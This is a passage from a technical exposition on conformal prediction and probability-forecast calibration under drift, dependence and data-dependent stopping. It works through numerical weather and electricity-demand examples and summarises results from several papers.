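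Suppose the errors on nine past days, in gigawatts and in order of size, were 0.05, 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.52, 0.70 and 1.10. For 80% coverage, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the interval is the prediction plus or minus the eighth smallest error, 0.70 GW. If the nine days and tomorrow are exchangeable, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks among them. The interval covers tomorrow's demand when that rank is eight or lower, which has a probability of 8/10. For 95% coverage, k is 9.5 rounded up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the interval is infinitely wide. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 past days.

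This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate. A poor model has large errors and therefore wide intervals, but the same coverage. Coverage also can't exceed the target by more than 1/(n + 1) if no two errors tie.

The guarantee is only an average over possible past records, and the chance that the next interval contains the outcome varies from one record to another. If the draws are independent and come from one continuous distribution, this chance has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for a 90% interval based on 99 past days, and 0.9 points for one based on 999.

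*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of coverage falling below its target when observations are not exchangeable. The experiment used records from 1996 to 1999 to predict electricity transfers between two Australian states from prices and demand, with a version of conformal prediction that refits the model for each prediction. The target was 90%, but the intervals covered 85.2% of outcomes. Most of the shortfall came in the middle of the record, when transfers were noisier. Shuffling the 3,444 observations, which makes them exchangeable, raised the same method's coverage to 89.9%.

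### A known change in the features

Sometimes the forecaster knows how tomorrow differs from the past. Suppose hot days made up 10% of the last 1,000 days but will make up 40% of the coming season. The model's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 GW on mild days and between 0 and 2 GW on hot ones. Ordinary split conformal prediction gives an interval of about ±0.95 GW, which covers 95% of mild days but only 47% of hot ones. Over the coming season, it would cover 76% of days.

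In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published a correction for this situation, which they called covariate shift. The distribution of the features may change, but the distribution of the outcome given the features must stay the same. The forecaster weights each past day by the density ratio, or how common its features will be divided by how common they were. A hot day gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and a mild day 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The forecaster weights tomorrow the same way and treats its unknown error as infinite. The 90% interval must be wide enough that the past errors inside it account for 90% of the total weight. In the example, this widens it to ±1.52 GW, which covers every mild day and 76% of hot days, or just over 90% of the season.

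The reasoning is similar to the ranking argument. Suppose we know the errors of all 1,001 days, including tomorrow's, but not which one is tomorrow's. Under exchangeability, each error has a probability of 1/1,001 of being tomorrow's. *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (2024) gives a formula for this probability in the general case, which divides the total probability of the orderings in which a given error comes last by the total probability of all orderings. When only the distribution of the features has changed, this probability is proportional to the density ratio.

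*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows that when a shift is left uncorrected, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of errors. In the example, the probability of an error above 1 GW rises from 5% to 20%, so the distance is 15 percentage points. The actual loss is 14 points.

Reweighting fails if the forecaster gets the ratio wrong. According to Barber and colleagues, it can then lose coverage even on exchangeable data, which needs no correction. The ratio was obvious with two kinds of days, but it is hard to estimate with many features. In another of their experiments, they used data from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in the 1,957 counties elsewhere. The conformal prediction intervals covered only 74.3%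 of those counties. Nobody knows the density ratio for the counties' features, or whether people with the same features voted alike in both regions.

The method also fails if the relationship between the features and the outcome changes. After households install heat pumps, demand on a cold day is higher than it was on equally cold days before, and no weighting by temperature corrects for that. People who react to the published forecast can cause a similar change.

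Correia and Louizos try to learn the weights from new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. In classification, a forecaster can calculate the error score that each possible label would give. The smallest and largest scores for each new case bracket the unknown distribution of true scores. Correia and Louizos use this to bound the loss of coverage, averaged over all possible targets, and pick weights that make the bound small. They note that the bound can be loose when nothing is known about the shift.

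### Slow drift

If the forecaster believes only that recent days resemble tomorrow more than old ones do, the weights can depend on age alone. Barber and colleagues fix a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each past day in advance and give tomorrow a weight of 1. As before, the interval has to be wide enough for the errors inside it to carry 90% of the total weight. For data with any joint distribution, they prove that

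loss of coverage ≤ Σ_i w_i d_i / (1 + Σ_i w_i).

Here d_i measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence of errors changes, in total variation, when day i and tomorrow swap places.

To see why, suppose we pick one of the n + 1 days at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. There is at most a 10% chance that its error is too large for the interval, because the days with such errors carry at most 10% of the weight. If swapping the chosen day i with tomorrow leaves the distribution unchanged, the same limit applies to tomorrow. Otherwise, tomorrow's chance can exceed 10% by at most d_i. Averaging over the choice of day gives the bound.

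For exchangeable data, every d_i is zero, so the weights do not reduce coverage. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) concludes that a forecaster who suspects drift can limit the loss of coverage by giving recent data more weight.

When days are independent, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of day i and tomorrow. If this distance grows by at most 0.0001 for each day of age, weighting 1,000 past days equally loses at most 10 percentage points of coverage. Under the same drift, weights that shrink by a factor ρ for each day of age limit the loss to 2 × 0.0001/(1 − ρ), however long the record is. If the distribution instead jumped once, k days ago, and was otherwise constant, the loss with the same weights is at most ρ^k.

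| Decay ρ | Total weight of past days | Loss under drift, at most | Days after a jump until the bound is below 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.2 points | 29 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.4 points | 59 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 2 points | 299 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 20 points | 2,995 |

The first row has the smallest loss but is useless for a 90% target. The weights on past days never quite add up to 90% of the total, so the interval is always infinitely wide.

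Barber and colleagues used ρ = 0.99 in their experiments. They simulated 2,000 observations in which the relation between features and outcome changed abruptly twice, and also reran the electricity data.

| Method | Coverage with jumps | Width | Coverage on electricity data | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.5% | 5.99 | 85.2% | 0.565 |
| More weight on recent errors | 88.4% | 6.83 | 89.0% | 0.606 |
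| The same, with a model fitted mainly to recent data | 90.6% | 4.13 | 89.3% | 0.527 |

Weighting the errors restored most of the coverage but widened the intervals. Also fitting the model to recent data made the intervals narrower than the original ones.

A forecaster usually can't calculate the bound, because it depends on distances between unknown distributions. A forecaster who knows only that drift is slow can choose sensible weights, but can't tell whether coverage will be 89% or 80%. The bound also doesn't show whether coverage will fall below the target, as it does when outcomes become noisier over time, or rise above it, as it does when they become less noisy.

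The bound can be small even when the data are far from exchangeable. In an example from Barber and colleagues, an event has a probability of 51% on even days and 49% on odd days. Over a long record, the alternation makes the data easy to distinguish from any exchangeable sequence. But swapping one pair of days is almost undetectable, so coverage falls by at most 4 percentage points.

### Dependence that fades with time

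Swapping two days matters more when neighbouring days resemble each other. If a January day is swapped with a day from the middle of a heatwave, both stand out from their new neighbours, so d_i can be large even in a climate that never changes. Yet forecasters have often found that split conformal prediction works well on time series.

*Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) explained this with an assumption called β-mixing. The coefficient β(τ) measures the dependence between the record up to some day and the record that starts after a gap of τ days. It is the total variation distance between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. A process is β-mixing if this distance goes to zero as the gap grows. Many standard time-series models meet the condition, including many Markov chains, in which the future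 depends on the past only through the present state.

The proof replaces the ranking argument with two approximations. Over a long enough calibration period, the share of forecast errors below a limit is close to the probability that an error falls below it, even if the errors are dependent. Tomorrow's outcome is also nearly independent of the data used to fit the model, if those data are old enough. For a stationary series, meaning one whose distribution doesn't change over time, the loss of coverage is at most the sum of the two approximation errors. This bound is of order √(τ/n) + 2β(τ) for the best choice of τ, up to logarithmic factors.

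Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, suspected that the true loss is smaller. In their simulations, each error was the sum of the latest t + 1 terms in a series of independent random numbers. The loss of coverage appeared to be proportional to t/n, without a square root. They then proved that, for a stationary series and a model fitted to separate data,

loss of coverage ≤ τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)

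for every gap τ, so the forecaster can count on the smallest of these values.

The proof moves whole blocks of days instead of single days. It cuts the record of n + 1 days in two, leaves out τ days between the parts, and puts the later part first. Neighbouring days within each part stay together, and if the parts are almost independent, the swap hardly changes the joint distribution. Each cut puts a different day last, in tomorrow's place, and over all possible cuts every day appears there, so tomorrow is about as likely as an average day to have one of the largest errors. Leaving out τ days shifts each rank by at most τ, which accounts for the term τ/(n + 1).

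Suppose, for example, that errors in demand forecasts are related only through the weather, which is either calm or stormy and has a 90% chance of staying the same the next day. Then β(τ) is at most 0.8^(τ+1)/2. With 999 past days, a gap of 23 days gives the smallest bound, 0.023 + 0.005, or 2.8 percentage points.

| Past days | Oliveira and colleagues, ignoring constants and logarithms | Barber and Pananjady |
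|---|---|---|
| 99 | 40 points | 17 points |
| 999 | 15 points | 2.8 points |
| 9,999 | 5 points | 0.4 points |

Barber and Pananjady also show that their bound can't be much improved. For a 90% target and any value b between 0 and 1, there is a stationary series for which the bound is at most b and the loss of coverage is at least 0.225b.

Two common practices make the bound larger. The first is using the last L days as inputs to the model, which changes the first term to (τ + L)/(n − L + 1). With L = 7, the bound for 999 past days rises from 2.8 to 3.5 points. Even for independent data it is then 0.7 points, because errors that share inputs are no longer exchangeable. The second is fitting the model on the days just before the calibration period, since the model may do unusually well on the first few calibration days. In the weather example without the extra inputs, allowing for this raises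 the bound from 2.8 to 3.2 points.

Other conformal methods can be less robust. The jackknife calculates the error for each past day by refitting the model without that day. The neighbouring days stay in, however, and under dependence they can make the omitted day too easy to predict. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) leaves out a whole block of days instead. According to Gui and colleagues, the paper also documents severe undercoverage by the ordinary jackknife, even when the dependence is short-lived.

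The mixing bound weakens when conditions persist. If the weather has a 99% chance of staying the same each day, a spell lasts 100 days on average instead of ten, and the bound for 999 past days rises from 2.8 to 20 points. A trend or a lasting change in consumption violates stationarity, so the bound no longer applies.

Even with more data, the guarantee still averages over possible pasts, and when observations depend on each other, coverage can vary greatly with the most recent past. Suppose half of all days are stormy, the weather matches the previous day's 90% of the time, and an interval covers demand on every calm day and on 80% of stormy days. Its coverage is 90% overall, but 98% after a calm day and 82% after a stormy one.

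### When the analyst chooses the moment

All these guarantees assume that the time of the forecast doesn't depend on the data. In practice, an analyst may collect data until the interval looks narrow enough, then stop. In *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026) study how to guarantee 90% coverage however the analyst decides when to stop, for independent draws from one distribution. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring that the lowest coverage of any prediction set in the sequence be at least 90% on average.

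Ordinary split conformal prediction doesn't meet this condition. In 100 simulated streams of 100,000 observations each, the coverage of the least reliable interval in each stream averaged 83.8% with a 90% target and 68.4% with an 80% target. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla's method uses a higher quantile of past errors, with an extra margin that shrinks as data accumulate. To set the margins, the analyst divides a fixed allowance for error among all possible stopping times, and can give more of it to the likely ones. With this method, the averages were 89.0%, still slightly below the 90% target, and 81.1% with the 80% target.

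They also give a stricter version, in which all the sets have at least 90% coverage at once, with a probability of at least 90%. One formula for it requires the following quantiles:

| Past observations | Quantile of past errors used for 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| 100 | none is high enough, so the set is infinite |
| 1,000 | 94.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% |

Extending this to changing distributions requires knowing how they change. Fang mentions a 2026 method by Hultberg and colleagues that reweights past data by a known ratio, as in covariate shift. When the change is unknown, the impossibility result rules out a guarantee for each set, so Fang controls the average probability of a miss instead.

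This average differs from the observed miss rate that the adaptive update keeps on target. Sets with a 15% chance of missing may miss only 10% of the time by luck. But if a miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0, each result minus the probability of a miss given the past has mean zero, as in Hart's proof, so the observed rate can't stay far from the average probability for long. With 90% probability, the difference stays within one of Fang's margins at all times. This margin is 5.8 percentage points after 1,000 bounded sets and 1.9 points after 10,000.

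Fang's method runs the adaptive update on the number of misses plus this margin and a buffer for sudden changes. With a probability of at least 90%, the average chance of a miss then never exceeds 10%. Because of the margin, the observed miss rate after 1,000 bounded sets can be no more than 4.2%, so the sets have to be wider than a 10% target would suggest. The method can hardly ever announce a bounded set before the tenth day, because a shift could make a miss almost certain on the day it does, and one such day in the first nine would put the average above 10%.

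A forecaster can require the same protection over only the most recent days. If this window has a fixed length, some excess width always remains, and if it is shorter than ten days, bounded sets are impossible. If the window grows fast enough with the record, the excess width disappears in the long run.

### What a long-run guarantee costs on stable data

A forecaster who doesn't know whether the data are stable might want correct long-run coverage on every sequence, and also next-round coverage close to the target if the data turn out to be independent draws from one distribution. In November 2026, Gui and colleagues worked out when these two aims conflict.

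For every sequence and every number of rounds T, the number of misses is required to differ from αT by at most κT^(1−β), where κ is a constant of at least one half. The observed miss rate is then within κT^(−β) of its target, α. A larger β makes the requirement stricter.

On independent data, they compare the method with an oracle that knows the distribution and has next-round coverage of exactly 1 − α. The cost is the expected number of rounds in which one of the two covers the outcome and the other misses it. Ordinary split conformal prediction has a cost of order √T, because its next-round coverage after t rounds is typically off by about 1/√t. No method can do better than order √T for all distributions, even without a long-run requirement. With the requirement, the lowest achievable cost is of order

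T^max(1/2, β).

The requirement therefore doesn't change the rate as long as β is at most 1/2, and above that the cost grows like T^β.

The change happens at β = 1/2 because the oracle's misses are random. For a 90% target, each round has an independent 10% chance of a miss, so after a million rounds the oracle typically has about 300 more or fewer misses than the expected 100,000. With κ = 1/2 and β = 0.3, the rule allows up to 7,900 excess misses, so the oracle would almost never break it. With β = 0.7, the limit is only about 32, and following the oracle would break the rule repeatedly.

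Gui and colleagues turn this into a lower bound by dividing the T rounds into blocks, each long enough for the oracle's excess to move, on average, twice as far as the rule allows. This movement grows like the square root of the block's length, so the length must be of order T^(2−2β). A method that satisfies the rule must therefore differ from the oracle about T^(1−β) times per block. There are about T^(2β−1) blocks, which gives T^β differences in total. The argument holds even for a method that is given the distribution, so these differences come from the rule itself and not from having to learn the distribution.

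Their method for achieving the best rate is simple. Each round, the forecaster calculates the ordinary split conformal set and then checks the count:

1. If a miss would push the excess above its upper limit, announce the set of all outcomes.
2. If a hit would push the excess below its lower limit, announce the empty set.
3. Otherwise, announce the split conformal set.

With κ = 1/2 and β = 1/2, for instance, the limit in round 10,000 is 50. If the excess is 49.5 misses, another miss would raise it to 50.4, above the limit, so the forecaster announces the set of all possible outcomes. The split conformal calculation still uses the outcomes from all rounds, including rounds like this one.

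This truncation satisfies the rule on every sequence. To bound its effect on independent data, Gui and colleagues show that truncating two sequences of hits and misses at most doubles the number of rounds in which they differ. The truncated method therefore stays close to a truncated oracle. If β is below 1/2, truncating the oracle changes a bounded number of rounds on average, because the limit grows faster than the oracle's random excess. For larger β, it changes on the order of T^β rounds.

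At the strictest setting, β = 1 with κ = 1/2, the limits determine almost every round of a 90% forecast, and the method becomes the everything-or-nothing trick that Perdomo and Recht analysed.

The adaptive update accumulates more error because it moves its threshold after every round, even when the threshold is already right. To meet a requirement with a given β, its step size must shrink like t^(−(1−β)). With step size η, the update relies mainly on about the last 1/η rounds, so its threshold fluctuates by about √η around the correct value. Split conformal prediction uses all t past rounds and has an error of about 1/√t. Over T rounds, the adaptive update's fluctuations add up to a total error of order T^((1+β)/2), which is higher than necessary for every β between 0 and 1. Gui and colleagues prove this for error scores whose density is neither too high nor too low anywhere.

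| β | Excess misses allowed after a million rounds (κ = 1/2) | Cost of truncation, ignoring constants | Cost of the adaptive update, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7,900 | 1,000 | 7,900 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.7 | 32 | 16,000 | 126,000 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 250,000 | 500,000 |

In simulations with 250,000 rounds and 500 repetitions, the losses grew at about the predicted rates. The adaptive update did worse than truncation for all three values of β tested, even though it started from the correct threshold, which truncation had to learn.

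When data drift, truncation still guarantees long-run average coverage but not good coverage in the next round. Its underlying split conformal sets weight old and new errors equally, and the limits may not force a correction until many misses have accumulated. Gui and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Liang, Ren and Chen that detects drift in independent observations and recalibrates at close to the best possible rate, but does not guarantee long-run coverage for every sequence. Whether one method can do both is an open question.

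## Serial dependence: what calibration misses and how to test it

Weather often persists, so rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely. Hart's proof showed that such dependence does not prevent calibration. But a forecaster who ignores the pattern can have as good a calibration record as one who always announces the true probability given the past.

### Dawid's theorem

Dawid imagines a critic who decides each evening whether to add the next day to a test set, for example because its forecast is near 30% or because today was rainy. Suppose the forecaster announces the true conditional probabilities and the test set grows without limit. Then, with probability one, the difference between the proportion of rainy days in the set and the average forecast for those days goes to zero, whatever random process produces the weather. This is Dawid's theorem about coherent forecasters, applied to a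 forecaster whose beliefs are true.

Like the surprises in Hart's proof, the residuals form a martingale difference sequence. Dawid divides the residual of the n-th day in the test set by n and adds up the results. The variance of this sum is at most

¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41,

however many days the set contains. A martingale with bounded variance settles down to a finite limit with probability one. The plain average of the residuals must then go to zero. If they kept averaging 0.1, for instance, the weighted sum would grow like 0.1 × ln n and never settle.

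### A perfect record that misses the pattern

In the earlier example, each day has a 90% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. It rains on half of all days in the long run, so a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated. But the forecast is 40 percentage points too low after a rainy day and 40 points too high after a dry one. If rainy and dry days strictly alternate, the same forecast is still calibrated but is off by 50 points every day.

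| Weather | Rain overall | Rain after a rainy day | Squared error of the 50% forecast | Squared error of the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Repeats with probability 0.9 | 50% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Alternates | 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 |

The calibration record looks the same in all three climates. A person who dislikes carrying an umbrella needlessly as much as getting soaked will make the wrong choice half the time if they rely on the 50% forecast. In the repeating climate, the same person could instead assume each day's weather will match the day before and be wrong on only 10% of days.

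Forecasters who learn from the data can make the same mistake. One of Dawid's examples is a forecaster who believes the days are independent and follows Laplace's rule. If the frequency of rain converges to a long-run value, these forecasts approach that value and are therefore calibrated. In the repeating climate, they approach 50%. Gupta and Ramdas (2023) observe in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* that online calibration methods that use no features also tend to predict values close to the running average.

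### Adding yesterday's weather to the tests

Dawid exposes this forecaster by looking only at the days that follow a rainy day. Forecaster can guard against this by treating yesterday's weather as a feature and adding two tests, one with weight 1 after rain and one with weight 1 after a dry day. For k tests, K29's bound on each weighted sum is √(kT). With two tests and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 141, or an average error of about 1.4%.

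But these two tests don't take the forecast value into account, so Forecaster can pass them with crude forecasts. In the repeating climate, K29 can forecast 100% after a rainy day if rain followed the previous rainy day, and 0% if it didn't. After a dry day, it can likewise go by what followed the previous dry day. It will then be completely wrong on 18% of days, so its average squared error will be 0.18, twice that of the true probabilities.

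A better set of tests multiplies each of these weights by the "tents" around 0%, 10%, …, 100%. A forecast of 50% after a rainy day would then add an average of about 0.4 to a total that has to stay small. Forecaster can make few such forecasts, so most forecasts after rain end up close to 90%.

The critic could also ask about the last two days, or the last ten. Forecaster can run a separate copy of K29 for each pattern of recent weather, which keeps every tent's total below the square root of the number of days with that pattern. But longer patterns occur on fewer days. The table assumes 10,000 days and equally common patterns.

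| Days of weather in the pattern | Number of patterns | Days with each pattern | Limit on each total, per day with that pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 32 | about 313 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10 | 32% |

The guarantee therefore covers patterns that the tests include and that occur often enough in the data. The tests in the table could all miss a 30-day cycle.

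### Checking rules

Forecaster can handle infinitely many tests if we care only about the limit. A checking rule selects the days on which a critic will compare forecasts with outcomes, such as all odd days or all days after rain. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (2003) that, for any countable collection of such rules, some forecasting scheme is calibrated on the days each rule selects, for every infinite sequence of outcomes. There are only countably many computer programs, so a single scheme can satisfy every checking rule that a program can implement.

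The collection can't include every possible set of days. One such set contains exactly the rainy days, and calibration on that set would require forecasts close to 100% on all of those days, which nobody can achieve when a fair coin decides the weather.

Critics can also check conditional probabilities. In *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, a checking rule assigns two events to each history, such as snow and any kind of precipitation. The critic then compares how often precipitation turned out to be snow with the forecaster's conditional probability of snow given precipitation.

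The theorem about countably many rules is about infinite sequences, so it gives no assurance about any particular 10,000 days.

### Calibrating a forecaster without losing their knowledge

Many forecasters know something about the weather but express it badly. A forecaster in the repeating climate might announce 70% after rain and 30% after a dry day. This forecaster has noticed the pattern but gives probabilities too close to 50%. Replacing them with a calibrated method that always announces 50% would remove the miscalibration, but it would also discard what they know about the pattern.

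Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, write the Brier score, which is the average squared error, as the sum of a refinement score and a calibration score. They group the days by forecast. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups, so it is low when the days in each group have similar outcomes. The calibration score is the average squared difference between each day's forecast and the frequency of rain in its group.

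| Forecast after rain | Forecast after a dry day | Refinement score | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the timid forecaster is miscalibrated, but their error is about half that of the forecaster who always says 50%. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

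In hindsight, the timid forecaster is easy to correct, by changing every 70% to 90% and every 30% to 10%. The Brier score then falls by exactly the calibration score. Foster and Hart call an improvement of at least this size "calibeating", and show that a very simple rule achieves it as the forecasts come in. Replace today's forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. If the original forecaster uses N different values, the new Brier score after t days exceeds the original refinement score by at most

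N(ln t + 1)/t.

For two values this is 0.016 after 1,000 days and 0.002 after 10,000, so the timid forecaster's score falls from 0.13 to about 0.09.

The proof compares the new forecast's squared error with the sum of squares around each group's own average. On the n-th day in a group, the new forecast is m, the frequency of rain on the earlier days in that group, so its squared error is (y − m)². That day increases the sum of squares around the group's average by (1 − 1/n)(y − m)². The two amounts differ by (y − m)²/n, which is at most 1/n, so over n days the differences add up to at most ln n + 1. The proof uses only arithmetic, so the bound holds for any weather and any forecaster, even if Nature sees the new forecast before choosing the outcome.

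Each forecast value has to recur often. If each value appears on just two days, the first dry and the second rainy, the refinement score is 0.25, but the corrected forecasts have a Brier score of at least 0.5.

Calibeating can use only the information contained in the groups. The constant 50% forecast puts all days into one group, and its corrected version still has an error of about 0.25. But Foster and Hart's theorem allows any labels for the groups, not only forecasts. If we label each day with both the forecast and yesterday's weather, the same rule soon corrects the 50% forecast to about 90% after rain and 10% after a dry day. Labelling each day with the forecasts of several experts gives a new forecast that calibeats each of them, although the number of groups can grow quickly.

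The corrected forecasts aren't always calibrated, but Foster and Hart also give a randomized method that calibeats the original forecaster and is calibrated to within the spacing of its grid. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that similar guarantees exist for the logarithmic loss.

Kuleshov and Ermon (2017) had already used a related idea in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*. They sort an existing model's forecasts into intervals and run a separate calibrated method in each one. The result is calibrated and almost as accurate as the original model, provided that accuracy is measured with a proper loss, such as squared error. With absolute error, calibration can make forecasts less accurate. If it rains on every third day, a constant forecast of one third is calibrated but has an average absolute error of 0.44, while always forecasting 0% has an error of 0.33.

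Correction can't replace missing knowledge, so Gupta and Ramdas improve the underlying model before they apply calibeating. They keep refitting Platt scaling, a two-parameter curve that converts a classifier's scores into probabilities. In one simulation, the features drifted away from the classifier's training data. Over the last 500 of 6,000 rounds, the original classifier was right 23.6% of the time and the refitted version was right 87.8% of the time, before any calibeating.

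Dawid raised a philosophical objection to all of this, arguing that coherent forecasters can't recalibrate their own sequential forecasts because they already knew their past record when they made each one. He answered that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would a statistical system, and be ready to replace them when they conflict with experience, even though this is incoherent.

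### How much of a gap is chance?

Even the true probabilities won't match a finite record exactly, so a critic needs to know how large a gap chance could produce. For correct one-day-ahead forecasts, the usual formula holds however strongly the days depend on each other. The sum of the residuals has mean zero and variance

Σ p(1 − p),

because the expected products of different residuals are zero. With the true forecasts of 90% and 10%, this is 90 after 1,000 days. The standard deviation is about 9.5 days, so an excess of 30 rainy days would be strong evidence against the forecasts.

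For the constant 50% forecast, the formula gives a variance of 250 and a standard deviation of about 16. Here it is badly wrong. The residuals are +0.5 on rainy days and −0.5 on dry ones, and their correlation is 0.8 one day apart, 0.64 two days apart and 0.8^k in general. This multiplies the variance by about

1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 9.

The true standard deviation is about 47 days, and 1,000 days give only as much information about the average as 111 independent days. A test that uses the ordinary formula and a 5% significance level will reject the 50% forecast about half the time, even though the forecast is right on average.

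Dependence can also keep this test from detecting errors. When dry and rainy days alternate, the sum of the residuals never exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, so the critic will never reject the 50% forecast.

Whether a rejection is a mistake depends on what the critic wants to test. Bröcker (2022), in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, distinguishes two hypotheses:

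- Given today's forecast, the event has the probability that the forecast states.
- Given today's forecast and all earlier forecasts and outcomes, the event has the probability that the forecast states.

The constant forecast satisfies only the first, weaker hypothesis, but the variance formula relies on the second. A critic can test the second directly by counting how often rain follows rain. Out of 1,000 days in the repeating climate, about 500 follow a rainy day, and it rains on about 450 of them. The forecast implies 250, with a standard deviation of 11, so the observed count is about 18 standard deviations too high.

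Bröcker's own test checks for errors at any forecast value without binning the forecasts. It orders the days from lowest forecast to highest and adds up the residuals one by one. If the forecasts are correct, this running total behaves like a random walk. The test rejects calibration at the 5% level if the total ever gets further from zero than about 2.24 × √(Σ p(1 − p)).

The theory assumes that the forecasts and outcomes form a stationary process whose long-run averages converge, that no single forecast value has a positive probability, and that each outcome is known before the next forecast is made. In simulations with 91 to 728 days of strongly autocorrelated data, the test wrongly rejected correct probability forecasts 3.6% to 4.9% of the time.

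The power of Bröcker's test varied with the kind of error. A standard regression test detected one smooth distortion of rain probabilities more often than Bröcker's test did, especially in short records. For forecasts of a quantity's mean, Bröcker chose errors that a straight-line correction couldn't reduce. The regression test had almost no power against these errors, while his test detected them increasingly well as they grew and the record lengthened. However, the guarantee that his test will eventually detect an error covers only violations of the first hypothesis, so the test may well miss a forecaster's failure to use yesterday's weather.

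### Checking forecasts of a whole distribution

A forecast of tomorrow's temperature or a share's return can be an entire probability distribution. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, reduce each forecast to a single number z, the probability it gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecast gave a 30% chance of 12 °C or lower and the temperature was 12 °C, z = 0.3.

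If every forecast is the true distribution given the past, the values of z are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, however the temperatures depend on each other. This is because z has the same even distribution after every possible history, so knowing the history doesn't help to predict z.

Diebold and colleagues recommend two plots. The first is a histogram of z, which shows whether the forecasts are right overall. Too many values near 0 and 1, for instance, mean that the forecast distributions are too narrow. The second plots the autocorrelations of z, and of the squares, cubes and fourth powers of its deviations from the mean, to show whether the forecasts have missed a pattern over time. They prefer plots to formal tests alone because a test that rejects the forecasts doesn't show what is wrong with them.

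They tried this on 8,000 simulated daily returns in which calm and turbulent periods alternate and extreme returns are common. They fitted forecasting models to the first half and checked the forecasts on the second.

| Forecast | Histogram of z | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| The same normal distribution every day | clearly uneven | strong in the squares |
| The long-run distribution of returns every day | almost even | strong in the squares |
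| Changing volatility, normal distribution | slightly uneven | none visible |
| Changing volatility, correct distribution | even | none visible |

Like the constant 50% forecast of rain, the long-run distribution is right overall, and only the autocorrelations show that it does not account for whether the market is calm or turbulent. Forecasts of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1979 to 1995 showed much the same pattern, except that even the best model left the histogram slightly uneven.

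The method assumes continuous outcomes, and its confidence bands don't allow for uncertainty in a model's fitted parameters. Diebold and colleagues don't report how often it detects errors, and they simulate only one series. Wrong forecasts can also produce values of z that are perfectly uniform and independent. For example, tomorrow's value might follow a bell curve centred on today's value, while a forecaster mixes this curve, half and half, with a copy shifted up or down by the toss of a coin. The errors from the upward and downward shifts cancel out in z.

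### Betting against the forecasts

Ordinary tests require the critic to fix the length of the record in advance. A critic who checks the results every week and stops as soon as they look bad will reject correct forecasts too often. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) avoids this by turning the test into a series of bets, much like Skeptic's bets against Forecaster.

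The critic starts with a capital of 1 and bets all of it every day, at odds that would be fair if the forecasts were calibrated. The factor by which a bet multiplies the capital is called an e-value, and its expected value is at most 1 when the forecasts are calibrated. Ville's inequality then implies that the capital has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. The critic can therefore check the capital every day and reject calibration at the 5% level the first time it reaches 20.

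A critic can test the constant 50% forecast in the repeating climate by betting as if yesterday's weather had a 90% chance of returning. Each repeat multiplies the critic's capital by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each change multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After nine repeats and one change, the capital is 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40, times its starting value, so ten days can be enough to reject the forecast. A critic who ignored yesterday's weather would not have this advantage.

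In practice the critic has to learn how to bet from earlier days. Arnold and colleagues estimate the distribution of past values of z and bet that the next value will follow it. For forecasts one day ahead, the protection against false alarms holds even if the climate isn't stationary and temperatures depend on each other. But their bets are designed to detect forecasts that are biased, too narrow or too wide, and are poorly suited to detecting a pattern that leaves the overall distribution of z even.

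They measured power on 360 independent simulated observations, with forecasts whose mean or variance was wrong by up to 0.5. When the critic could stop early, their betting tests had about as much power at the 5% level as established tests. The classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far z is from a uniform distribution, was better at detecting bias and worse at detecting a wrong spread. When the critic looked only at the final capital, the betting tests had less power than the classical tests. The observations were independent, so these results don't measure the tests' power on dependent data.

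Arnold and colleagues also tested forecasts for 22 German weather stations, using about 1,900 days of data from each. For wind speed in Schwerin one day ahead, the histogram of z over the whole period looked nearly even and the final capital was close to zero, although it had been above ten million at the end of 2011. The forecasts had been biased one way until then and the other way afterwards, so the errors cancelled in the histogram. For temperatures on the island of Helgoland, the capital grew mainly in the first half of each year, because the forecasts were biased only from January to June.

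### Forecasts several days ahead

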